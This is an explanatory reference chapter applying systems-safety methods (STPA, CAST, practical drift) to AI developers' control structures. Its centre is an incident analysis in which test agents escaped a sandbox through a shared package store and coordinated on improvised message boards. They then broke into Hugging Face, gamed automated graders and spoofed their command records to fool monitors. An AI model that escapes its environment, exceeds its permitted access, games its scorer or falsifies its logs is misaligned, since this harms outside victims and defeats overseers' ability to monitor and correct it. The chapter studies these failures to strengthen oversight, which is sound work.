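Analysts who treat an AI system only as a controlled process will concentrate on limiting and monitoring it. If they also treat it as a controller, they have to consider its goals and beliefs. It may have the right goal but wrongly believe it has permission to delete a file, or it may have accurate beliefs but a different goal from the one its developer intended. Clearer instructions could correct the mistaken belief but might not change the goal. STAMP can describe both problems, but it provides no way to find out what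 an AI system's goal is.

AI systems can also control one another. In Carlucci and colleagues' model of a developer, 5 of the 15 controllers are AI systems that monitor other models, filter the monitors' warnings or review code. The other ten are six human roles and four kinds of automated infrastructure. An analyst should trace each important warning from the AI model to the person who can act on it, and count how many AI systems it passes through. If every route passes through AI systems closely related to the suspect model, the developer has little independent feedback.

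Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) organise their analysis around this double role in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. In writing on AI, "loss of control" can mean anything from a sudden escape from a laboratory to a gradual loss of human influence. Barrett and colleagues compiled prompts that take an analyst through each part of a control loop and link its weaknesses to characteristics of AI. They tried the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

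Barrett and colleagues consider only a simple control loop in everyday operation, leaving out groups of AI agents, systems that alter their own training, and arrangements in which no single controller is in charge. They ask how people could keep control if a more capable system exists. They do not try to solve alignment or say whether a developer should deploy such a system. Simon Mylius showed earlier, in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), that analysts could apply STPA to an advanced AI system.

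### What published safety frameworks leave out

In the most detailed of these analyses, Carlucci and colleagues studied a generic developer whose staff use an AI agent to write code. They reconstructed the developer's safeguards from material that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published, and from laws and research on controlling AI. They then applied three methods, each suited to a different kind of weakness.

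The first, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), checks whether a plan for running a system is complete. Carlucci and colleagues wrote such a plan for their generic developer and looked for controllers, actions or feedback that the plan needed but the published sources did not specify. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The sources describe monitoring and access restrictions in some detail, but include much less about who sets the rules behind them. For example, they describe automatic checks on which commands an AI agent may run, but not who keeps the list of permitted commands up to date.

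Four actions had no named person or team responsible for them at all:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access;
- assessing catastrophic risks from internal use;
- pausing or restricting a model that staff no longer trust;
- reporting incidents to the regulator.

A developer may well have assigned these jobs without saying so publicly. But California law requires developers to assess these risks and report incidents, so Carlucci and colleagues argue that outsiders should be able to check who is responsible.

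Carlucci and colleagues also found that the sources name an executive safety officer who can authorise temporary internal use of a model before its audit is complete, but nobody with a matching power to reduce a deployment. Their own table also gives this officer general authority to approve or restrict the scope of deployment, so the power that nobody is named as holding is specifically the power to pull back a model already in use.

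This asymmetry can matter even if managers rarely expand access. Suppose they approve two exceptions to the access rules each month. After a year there will be 24 if nobody has the job of removing them, but never more than eight if each one expires after four months. Under economic pressure, many people will ask for exceptions, but few will have a reason to ask for their removal.

Using the second method, STPA, Carlucci and colleagues listed about 250 ways control could fail and grouped them into about 30 types. Several involve delay. Anthropic and OpenAI describe reviewing an agent's work after a session ends, and OpenAI reports a delay of about 30 minutes. If a model takes a harmful action in the first minute of a six-hour session, the review may come almost six and a half hours later. Some developers also automatically block risky actions as they happen, so the delay matters most for harmful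 actions that look ordinary at first.

The third method is Hollnagel's FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method). Analysts divide the work into activities and ask what happens when ordinary variations in several of them combine. Carlucci and colleagues noticed that the developer's policies influence four activities at once: how engineers direct the agent, what the agent may do, how reviewers check its code, and how monitors watch it.

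This leads to what they call correlated control drift. Staff add exceptions to the agent's permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows, and nobody updates the agent's instructions after a model upgrade. Each change is reasonable, but they all weaken control because they respond to the same desire for productivity, fatigue with false alarms and growing trust.

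Suppose four independent safeguards each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions, so that together they miss 1 in 10,000. If one safeguard starts to miss 20 per cent, the combined miss rate doubles. If all four do, it rises sixteenfold, to 16 in 10,000, but a manager responsible for only one safeguard would see only that safeguard's miss rate double.

Carlucci and colleagues describe three further patterns:

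- **A new model behind old safeguards.** An upgrade changes the agent's behaviour overnight, while the monitors remain adjusted to its predecessor.
- **A codebase full of the agent's work.** The agent's code and tests gradually become the standard by which staff and monitors judge its later work.
- **Reviewers who read the explanation first.** The agent submits its code with an account of what the code does, and even careful reviewers may check that account without forming their own view.

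All of these patterns can occur without the agent trying to deceive anyone. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a system that deliberately evaded its monitors would violate this assumption.

### Objections to the method

One objection to STAMP is that its general claim, that accidents result from inadequate control, is true by definition. If "inadequate control" means whatever failed to prevent an accident, the claim explains nothing. This criticism is fair, so the model is worth using only if it helps people find specific weaknesses they would otherwise have missed, preferably before an accident.

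The best evidence that it does comes from a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team examined part of it with HAZOP, the section-by-section method that Carlucci and colleagues chose not to use. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement to shut off a gas supply in certain circumstances, and the omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team then applied STPA without knowing about the fire. It had less than half as many people and less than half the time, yet it identified the causes of the fire and the corrections needed.

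Leveson calls this the most scientific comparison with HAZOP and admits that there are very few others. The comparison also favours STPA in one respect, because the plant had already suffered an accident that HAZOP had missed. A fairer test would compare the two methods on many plants chosen before anyone knew what would go wrong. No comparison of this kind exists for AI developers. Carlucci and colleagues discarded two patterns that the method suggested, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality control. They have not confirmed that the patterns they kept occur in practice.

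Carlucci and colleagues concede that another team could start from the same documents and identify different controllers and hazards. But they argue that the method makes each judgement visible, so others can challenge it.

A developer could also use the disagreement by employing two teams. Suppose one finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first team has found two-thirds of the second team's scenarios. If the teams worked independently, it has probably found about two-thirds of all the scenarios, which suggests a total of around 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten remain. The estimate will be too low if the teams tend to miss the same scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to suggest scenarios, and two teams using the same model could easily miss the same ones.

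The lack of probabilities is a more serious problem for managers, who have to choose which of thirty scenarios to spend money on. Leveson argues that the usual numbers are misleading. She now defines risk by how effectively the controls enforce the safety constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. The handbook mentions aircraft batteries whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would release gas once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013 two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Carlucci and colleagues likewise declined to rank their findings, because they had no data on how often the problems occur.

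One bad estimate does not discredit all estimates, though, and a manager who refuses to use numbers still has to set priorities. Analysts can use STPA to identify which safeguards matter, and engineers can then measure how many deliberate violations each one catches and how long the response takes. These figures show whether control is getting stronger or weaker, but they don't give a probability of disaster.

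Finally, Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, which describe how developers intend to work. The documents may omit controls that exist and include others that have fallen out of use. The diagrams have the same limitation. Leveson and Thomas stress that an arrow from a controller to a process means only that the controller can give an order, not that anyone will give or obey it.

Only the developer has the records that would settle the matter. Carlucci and colleagues propose that developers publish summary figures and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, since the details could help an attacker. The data would include the time from alert to response, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the access rules. An auditor who found many old exceptions would know that the developer's access policy no longer matched what its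 models could access.

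## A CAST analysis of developers' mistaken beliefs about their own AI systems

AI developers seldom publish records of how their controls work in practice, but OpenAI released some after a serious incident in July 2026. AI agents, systems that use tools to work through long tasks on their own, escaped from an OpenAI test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble at least three times in the seven weeks before the break-in.

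CAST, the investigation method based on STAMP, suits this case because it requires investigators to work out what each controller believed and why. The analysis below is original to this reference and relies on public reports by OpenAI and outside investigators. Nobody involved in the incident has checked it.

### The five steps

CAST stands for Causal Analysis based on System Theory. In a summary of Leveson's handbook on the method, joelparkerhenderson, in *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, lists five steps:

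1. Assemble the basic information, including the loss, the hazard behind it, the safety constraints and an account of events that blames nobody.
2. Draw the control structure that existed to prevent this hazard.
3. Examine each controller's part in the loss, and find out why its actions seemed right at the time.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication, economic conditions or changes over time.
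5. Recommend improvements, make someone responsible for each, and check later whether they worked.

Investigators have applied CAST to the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. A developer that has already done an STPA can start with its existing control structure diagram.

Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, examined a model that an American health system used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Its engineers had trained it to predict future costs from past insurance claims, using cost as a substitute for medical need. But some groups of patients use fewer medical services than they need, so the model gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients.

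The model predicted what its engineers had trained it to predict, so Walsh and Schulker trace the loss to several people's beliefs rather than to a broken component. The engineers treated cost as an adequate measure of need, administrators approved a model whose workings they could not inspect, and doctors trusted its decisions. None of them received regular information about how the model performed on real patients. Putting doctors in charge of the decision would help only if they did not share the model's bias.

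OpenAI's case is harder to explain, because several people there did receive warnings.

### The sequence of events

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. To measure the agents' full abilities, the company had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Each agent ran in its own enclosed environment without direct internet access. But the agents shared an internal store of software packages, and weaknesses in it gave them a way out.

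The loss was the intrusion into Hugging Face, and the hazard was that agents under test could act on systems outside the test. One safety constraint was therefore that agents must not reach such systems, and another was that somebody must notice and stop any that did. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent leaves a file in the package store, the first known case |
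| 12–13 May | Agents in training runs begin leaving notes for one another there |
| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices a message board and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of the store |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the run and advise that they need not stop it |
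| 4–6 July | The store fails under the agents' activity. Staff discover the takeover, rebuild the store and block the routes they know about |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and stops the tests |
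| 21 July | OpenAI makes its part public |

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

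According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to one server to administrator access across several groups of machines. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. Before that discovery, on 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

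### What each controller believed

The control structure had at least five kinds of human controller. OpenAI states one of their beliefs almost directly when it says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know in early July about the message board or its significance. Most of the other beliefs in the table are inferences from what people did.

| Controller | Responsibility | What it believed | What was so | Missing feedback | Why the belief was reasonable |
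|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation team | Keep agents inside the test | Each agent was alone and offline | Agents could communicate and get online through the store | Routine checks of the agents' written reasoning | Each agent had its own environment and no direct internet access |
| On-call staff, 27 June | Judge whether an alert justifies stopping a test | The activity was not dangerous enough to stop | Agents had taken control of the store the day before | Signs of that takeover | A hacking test is likely to produce suspicious network activity |
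| Security staff, 5–6 July | Repair the store and close the way out | Blocking the known routes made it safe to resume | Another route was open | Evidence of how the rebuilt store would withstand capable agents | They had found the takeover and fixed the flaw behind it |
| Leadership, 5–7 July | Oversee detection and response | The problem was a security fault in one product | Agents in separate tests were working together | Earlier observations of the message board | A hijacked server looks like an ordinary security incident |
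| Outside bodies, chiefly Hugging Face | Protect their own systems | An unknown attacker had broken in | The attackers were another company's test agents | A warning from OpenAI | They could not see OpenAI's tests |

The on-call staff's decision on 27 June is the most instructive. They had found that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but they apparently misjudged what this could lead to.

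That judgement depends on more than the most likely outcome. Suppose that stopping a test loses one day of work, while an attack on another company does as much harm as losing 500 days. Stopping is then worthwhile if it removes a more than 1 in 500 chance of an attack. Someone who sees suspicious activity in a hacking test might put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and let the test continue. If they learned that agents had already reached the internet in May, they might raise their estimate to 1 in 100. An attack would still be very unlikely, but stopping the test would now prevent an expected loss of five days in exchange for one.

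OpenAI does not say whether the on-call staff knew about the observations in May. Either the information did not reach the people who could have used it, or they had it and weighed it badly.

The security staff made a different mistake. They removed a shared password and blocked the vulnerable parts of the store, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt version failed. Those failures would have looked encouraging to anyone who saw them, but three attempts were weak evidence of what tens of thousands of agents would find once the tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet less than 48 hours after the rebuilt store went online.

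MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* describes this pattern as a game of "whack a mole", in which people fix each symptom but not the process that produces it. Here, the process was a large number of persistent agents looking for any way around a task they could not solve, and blocking one route did not change that.

### What training had rewarded

An AI developer controls a model partly through training, and here too the feedback was misleading. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded the behaviour that led to the incident. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It used a weakness in the setup to get access to the original and copied it exactly. The automated grader marked the copy as correct and rewarded it, which made similar behaviour more likely.

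In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent found that its browser had excessive privileges, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time. OpenAI's review of past reasoning found that this kind of probing became more common during part of one of the training runs that produced the research model. Serious unauthorised communication also increased.

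The grader was a controller with a mistaken process model, because it in effect treated a correct result as evidence of an acceptable method. People at OpenAI could have known that graders can have this flaw, since the company has studied such "reward hacking" for a decade. They did not know how often it was happening in these runs until they looked back at them.

The delay also gave the problem time to grow. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents had a message board and access to the internet through the store. This security gap may have taught the model to look for gaps, and repairing the store would not remove what the model had learned. Staff who noticed the gap in May might reasonably have thought they could repair it later. OpenAI considers it likely that the gap affected what the model learned, but reports no comparison with a model trained without it.

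Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to use what they had learned. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, but they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That description fits the damage better than the causes, because more than a fifth of the tasks may have been impossible, OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving messages for two months. An organisation that considers such a combination rare is likely to underestimate how easily it could recur.

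### What the agents believed

The agents were controllers too, and their process model was also wrong. Within hours of starting the main message board, they worked out how to produce the secret code that counted as proof of success in each task. They could have submitted it and passed, but a paper they had read about ExploitGym led them to believe that the scorer would examine their records and reject a code obtained by the wrong method. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had no such check in place.

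The agents therefore set out to fool a check that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's account puts more emphasis on stealing solutions. On either account, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They were mistaken about the scorer, and a more accurate belief about it might have led them to cheat less noticeably, which OpenAI could have mistaken for real ability.

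Developers who suspect that a system is misaligned therefore have to find out whether its beliefs or its goals are at fault before deciding what to tell it.

### Falsified records

Controllers usually correct a wrong belief by checking what happened. Some of the agents interfered with this check too, by developing ways to make a record show one command while a different one ran. In one trial, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST".

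Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of such falsification in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (about 7 per cent). All the cases were small and obvious tests. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher, because their automated search missed at least one case they already knew about. More skilful falsification would also have been harder to find.

OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, saying that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless those logs are separate from the transcripts the outside investigators received. OpenAI could settle the question by comparing the 96 altered transcripts with the records its monitors use.

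The investigators' own feedback was also vulnerable, because they had far too much material to read and delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but say they might not have detected a lie. They checked what they could by hand and had exact times for 20 actions to test their reconstructed timeline against. Their broad findings are more reliable than their account of any particular agent's motives.

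The agents' written reasoning was one source of feedback that remained reliable. They showed little interest in altering it and often stated in it exactly what they were trying to do. At least 20 per cent of them expressed interest in tampering with their records, and in every case the investigators saw, the stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI had the evidence it needed, but before the incident it had monitored written reasoning mainly in internal coding work, and much less in research tests like these.

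OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible given how open the agents were, but the company made it after it knew what to look for. A warning also does no good if the people who receive it let the test continue, as happened after the alert of 27 June.

### Flaws in the structure as a whole

The fourth step of CAST is to look for weaknesses that affect several controllers at once. At OpenAI, the most important weakness was that no one combined the signals. One team noticed the escape in May, on-call staff saw the message board in June, and the leaders of the response still didn't know about the board in July. Each group could treat its own observation as a small problem, but together the observations showed that agents had been cooperating across separate tests and getting past the company's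 controls for weeks.

The way OpenAI sorts incidents probably made this worse. The company acknowledges that the behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents. A security engineer who finds a hijacked server will naturally look for the software flaw, while an alignment researcher who reads an agent's plan to cheat may think first about the training. Neither has an obvious reason to pass the evidence to the other.

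The protections also lagged behind the models. The store's design suited software that only installs packages. OpenAI says its controls balanced security and usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time, but it then relied on those controls while testing agents trained to persist and collaborate. Customers had stronger protection from the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products, which reduced the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions in experiments after the incident.

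OpenAI's planned improvements address many of these weaknesses. It is adding independent layers of network isolation, extending its monitoring to training and tests, and defining who can decide to pause an activity. The most useful change may be that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity when they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The new rule would have made pausing the default, provided that the alert counted as severe enough.

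CAST's fifth step also requires checking whether such a rule works. OpenAI could record how often staff fail to resolve an alert in 30 minutes and how often they then pause. If staff paused 95 per cent of the time in the first months and 60 per cent a year later, managers would know that practice was changing even if no accident had occurred. OpenAI could also run drills with staged escapes to test whether a warning noticed by one team reaches the others.

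### What the record shows about production pressure

A reader looking for economic pressure could see signs of it in three decisions that each saved time. The on-call staff let a test continue, cybersecurity tests resumed about a day after the rebuild, and the store's design gave up some security for convenience.

But they are equally consistent with people having thought the danger was small. OpenAI did not mention a deadline or a planned launch in its explanation of the incident. The research model was not for release, which removes one obvious source of pressure, although OpenAI may have needed the results for other models. To show that pressure contributed, an investigator would need evidence from the time, such as a message asking staff to finish the tests by a certain date or a rejected proposal to keep them switched off for longer. OpenAI has published nothing comparable to the Zeebrugge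 memorandum about early sailing.

The outside investigation could not fill this gap. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, and the agents' actions and reasoning, but not why staff made their decisions. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, so the escape in May and the discovery on 19 July fell outside it. The investigation also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and how the behaviour arose in training.

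These terms are open to criticism. The company under investigation chose the period and could redact any information that was not already public. The investigators had six days on site and spoke in depth with nine researchers. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. They worried that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and say this worry influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction.

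In the investigators' favour, OpenAI twice invited them back after the two days it had planned, and it supplied more than a thousand further transcripts when they pointed out gaps. They state that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they stand by those conclusions. Their findings about the agents deserve considerable weight because they rest on a large body of records, but the account of what staff and leaders knew comes from OpenAI alone.

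The lack of evidence about pressure is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Joelparkerhenderson's summary lists economics among the systemic factors that a CAST investigator should examine, and recommends a team independent of the managers involved. No such team has examined OpenAI's schedules, budgets or internal messages. This is relevant to METR's case for independent investigations of root causes.

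### Similar mistakes at other developers

Developers other than OpenAI have also run tests that were less closed than people thought. Anthropic had incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, and other developers' models have acted after mistaking parts of their surroundings for simulations. Wijk and colleagues add that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

Clearer information about which systems are real might stop a model from breaking into a real company that it mistakes for part of an exercise, but it would do little to stop intrusions like the one by OpenAI's agents, which knew that their attack was out of bounds. In both cases, the people running the test relied on a boundary that they had not adequately checked, so an independent attempt to escape the test environment before each series of tests would help with either.

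### Does "flawed process model" only rename ignorance?

A sceptic could object that the table of beliefs explains very little. Saying that the on-call staff had a flawed process model may just be a technical way of saying that they did not know what would happen. Every accident surprises somebody, so an investigator can always find a mistaken belief afterwards.

The objection is fair for one part of the incident. The agents used flaws in the package store that OpenAI says nobody had discovered. Calling the security staff's ignorance of those flaws a defect in their process model adds nothing. At most, the staff could have assumed that undiscovered flaws existed and planned for them.

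Elsewhere, the term helps to separate problems that need different remedies. One OpenAI team had seen the message board in May and the on-call staff had seen it in June, so it is false to say that OpenAI didn't know about it. The leaders didn't know, and better reporting could have informed them. Another report would not have helped the on-call staff, who needed a better idea of how such activity could develop, or a rule that didn't depend on their predicting it. The automated grader needed information about how agents had reached their answers.

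An investigator can avoid empty uses of the term by stating who held the belief, what information would have corrected it, and whether anybody already had that information. The investigator should also be able to name an action the controller would have taken differently. A belief that fails these tests does not belong in the explanation.

Some evidence suggests that CAST helps people find causes they would otherwise miss. For *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)*, Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021) taught the method to staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The staff then analysed two real events in small groups and compared their results with the official investigations. They reported that the official investigations had missed most of what they found with CAST, including mistaken engineering assumptions and the reasons behind unsafe actions.

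The trial is encouraging but is not strong evidence. An expert guided the groups, the participants judged the results themselves, and Thomas had written the STPA handbook with Leveson. Nobody tested whether the additional causes were correct or whether acting on them prevented anything, so the longer list of causes could contain more insight or just more speculation.

An investigator using CAST looks for the belief that made each decision seem sensible, and risks finding one even when the person had doubts but kept quiet or lacked the power to act on them. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" that stopping the test was not required, which leaves unclear who had the authority to stop it. If someone else had that authority, correcting the on-call staff's beliefs would have helped only if that person had listened to them.

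## Practical drift: how practice separates from written safety policy

In 2026, several teams at OpenAI each saw part of the agents' escape and dealt with that part. Scott Snook studied an earlier accident in which well-trained units misunderstood one another. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), he attributes it to practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". His theory explains how groups can each adapt their work sensibly and still cause a disaster when they have to rely on one another.

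### The shootdown of two Black Hawks

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. All four aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which protected Kurdish refugees after the 1991 Gulf War by keeping Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone. The weather was clear, and both flights were under the control of an AWACS, a radar plane whose crew tracks and directs other aircraft.

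Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, reconstruct the sequence of events. The helicopters entered the no-fly zone, reported to the AWACS and landed at Zakhu, a town near the border. They then took off for Irbil, much deeper in the zone. About an hour after the helicopters had entered, the F-15s arrived to check the zone for hostile aircraft. Almost everyone involved had told the fighter pilots that no friendly helicopters would be there.

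The lead pilot's radar picked up a slow, low-flying contact. He queried it electronically but did not receive the code that friendly aircraft used inside the zone. The AWACS controllers first told him they had no radar contact there, and later that they had one, without mentioning that it might be friendly. He flew past, mistook the helicopters for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq used, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "tally two", meaning only that he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot took this as confirmation, and each pilot fired at one helicopter.

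In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson traces the mistake to differences between what one group did and what another expected. The table lists four.

| What people expected | What happened | Who was unaware |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers hand aircraft over to a colleague responsible for the no-fly zone | AWACS crews kept helicopters with the controller for the route in, because their visits were usually short | The no-fly-zone controller, who did not know about the flight |
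| Controllers track helicopters from the code names of their destinations | The controller did not know which town "Lima" meant | The helicopter pilots |
| No friendly aircraft enters before the fighters have checked the zone | The helicopters had an official exemption | The F-15 pilots |
| Aircraft change their identification code on entering the zone | The Army's copy of the daily order did not mention a second code | The helicopter pilots |

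### Four states of a procedure

Snook describes drift as a cycle through four states. The state depends on whether people follow the written rule or do what the immediate task needs, and on how tightly units are coupled, meaning how much one unit's work depends at that moment on another's. Bisbey (2014) explains the cycle in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*.

| State | People act by | Coupling | What happens |
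|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Rule | Tight | Planners write detailed procedures for the worst case, in which every unit depends on the others |
| Engineered | Rule | Loose | Units follow the procedures on ordinary days, when much of what they require seems unnecessary |
| Applied | Task | Loose | Each unit keeps what its own work needs and drops the rest |
| Failed | Task | Tight | An unusual event makes the units depend on one another, and their adapted practices do not fit together |

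The engineered state does not last, because people keep having to choose between following the procedure and getting the work done. The applied state is efficient and can last for years. It does no harm as long as no unit needs the others to follow the written procedure. When helicopters spent only a few minutes just inside Iraq, AWACS crews left them with the same controller, which saved two handovers and caused no problems. On 14 April the helicopters stayed longer and went further, and the controller responsible for that airspace did not know they were there.

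Bisbey notes that when units suddenly have to rely on one another, people also tend to assume wrongly that the other units are following the written procedure, even though they often don't follow it themselves.

A clean record is weak evidence of safety. Provide Comfort had operated for more than three years, or about 1,100 days, without an accident. If the units' practices had no longer fitted together at all, but the units had needed to rely on one another on only one day in 1,000, they would still have had about a one-in-three chance of going that long without an accident.

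After a failure, organisations usually add rules. Practice then matches the written procedure again, but the procedure is now longer and fits ordinary work even less well, so drift can restart. After the shootdown, commanders required AWACS control of every flight in the zone and regular broadcasts of the helicopters' positions. The broadcasts may last longer than the control requirement, because pilots would notice if the broadcasts stopped.

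Bisbey also points out that nearly everything known about practical drift comes from studying accidents. Nobody has counted the units that drifted apart and never came to harm, so Snook's theory has the same weakness as Rasmussen's.

### What the STAMP analysis adds

Leveson looks further up the chain of command and finds another explanation for some of the apparent drift. The helicopter pilots stayed on the en route radio frequency after entering the no-fly zone. The operation's commander testified that his staff had presented this to him as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The F-15 pilots had a list of aircraft for which they should switch to an ordinary radio mode, but nobody had put Black Hawks on it. Leveson found this explanation only in a book by Joan Piper, the mother of one of the officers killed, and neither Snook nor the official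 investigators mention it.

Leveson calls the underlying problem asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a control structure changes while the parts that depend on it stay the same. When most of the operation's ground troops left in September 1991, the reorganisation abolished the post that coordinated the Army's helicopters with the Air Force. Nobody replaced the post or updated the operations plan.

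The commander got the wrong impression even though he had observed operations himself. He often flew as a passenger on the helicopters, where he heard the pilots report their positions to the AWACS and assumed that its crew was tracking them. He also flew F-16s and saw the helicopters' schedule at that squadron's briefings. The F-16 pilots had arranged to get the schedule because they sometimes flew low enough to meet a helicopter. The F-15 squadron across the street rarely flew low and had not arranged to get it. A manager who visits only the teams that have adapted well will learn little about the others.

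Leveson also disputes one of Snook's explanations, that the AWACS crew had never trained together as a team. Experienced controllers and instructors were just as confused about who was responsible for helicopters, so she thinks it more plausible that managers had never made this clear. Her argument raises a problem for the theory of drift. If there were no set procedures for helicopters, as one controller testified, the crews had no written rule to drift from. But Piper cites a manual that required them to record the position of helicopters in Iraq every two minutes. Leveson could not resolve the conflict, and says only that the handover practice had "probably" evolved for efficiency.

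The difference matters for prevention because managers can detect drift from a good rule by comparing crews' practice with the written text, but that comparison won't reveal a problem if there is no rule.

### How practical drift differs from its neighbours

Migration in Rasmussen's model requires steady pressure to save money or effort. Practical drift can involve such pressure, as with the skipped handovers, but units' practices can also diverge without it. The Army's and Air Force's copies of the daily order had differed for at least two years, and the difference saved no money or effort. Rasmussen is concerned with how close one way of working is to the boundary of safe operation, and Snook with whether several ways of working fit together. A developer with plenty of time and money could therefore still experience practical drift. Production pressure was also present before the shootdown.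 Defence cuts and more missions had left AWACS crews overworked, and this crew had received only one of the two required simulator sessions.

Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term, although Maritime Safety Innovation Lab attributes it to Snook. Vaughan developed it to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had repeatedly found damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and because each flight returned safely, they came to accept the damage as normal. Normalization of deviance changes how a group judges a warning sign it can see, whereas in practical drift there may be no warning sign, because each unit sees only its own work going well. Engineers who stop worrying about a model that sometimes conceals its errors have normalized deviance. An example of practical drift is when testers assume that the monitoring team will catch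 what they miss, while the monitoring team assumes the same of the testers.

A deliberate violation means breaking a rule while knowing that it applies. The lead F-15 pilot seems to have done this when he fired without reporting to the officer on the AWACS who had to approve the engagement. But Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* argues that commanders had not trained people consistently in the rules on using force, and that briefings had simplified those rules. Punishment might deter a pilot who knew the full rule, but it would not help one who had never properly learned it.

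Finally, an organisation can openly change the rule, which should keep written policy and practice consistent if everyone affected hears about the change. The helicopters were openly exempted from waiting for the fighters, but the F-15 pilots still had written orders that nobody could enter before them.

### Reported departures from a safety framework

AI developers' most prominent written rules are their safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards they require as models become more capable. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A year later, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four shortfalls:

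- it completed a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline;
- it replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomous ability without amending the policy, which arguably required an amendment;
- some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as having it reason step by step;
- in one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

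Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and said the delay had produced better tests. A three-day delay is trivial, and a placeholder is meant to be replaced. The missing techniques and the missing margin matter more, because both could lead a developer to underestimate how close a model is to a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic said its methods could not confidently predict the margin, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. This resembles Snook's applied state, in which people replace a rule that does not fit the work with a practice that does.

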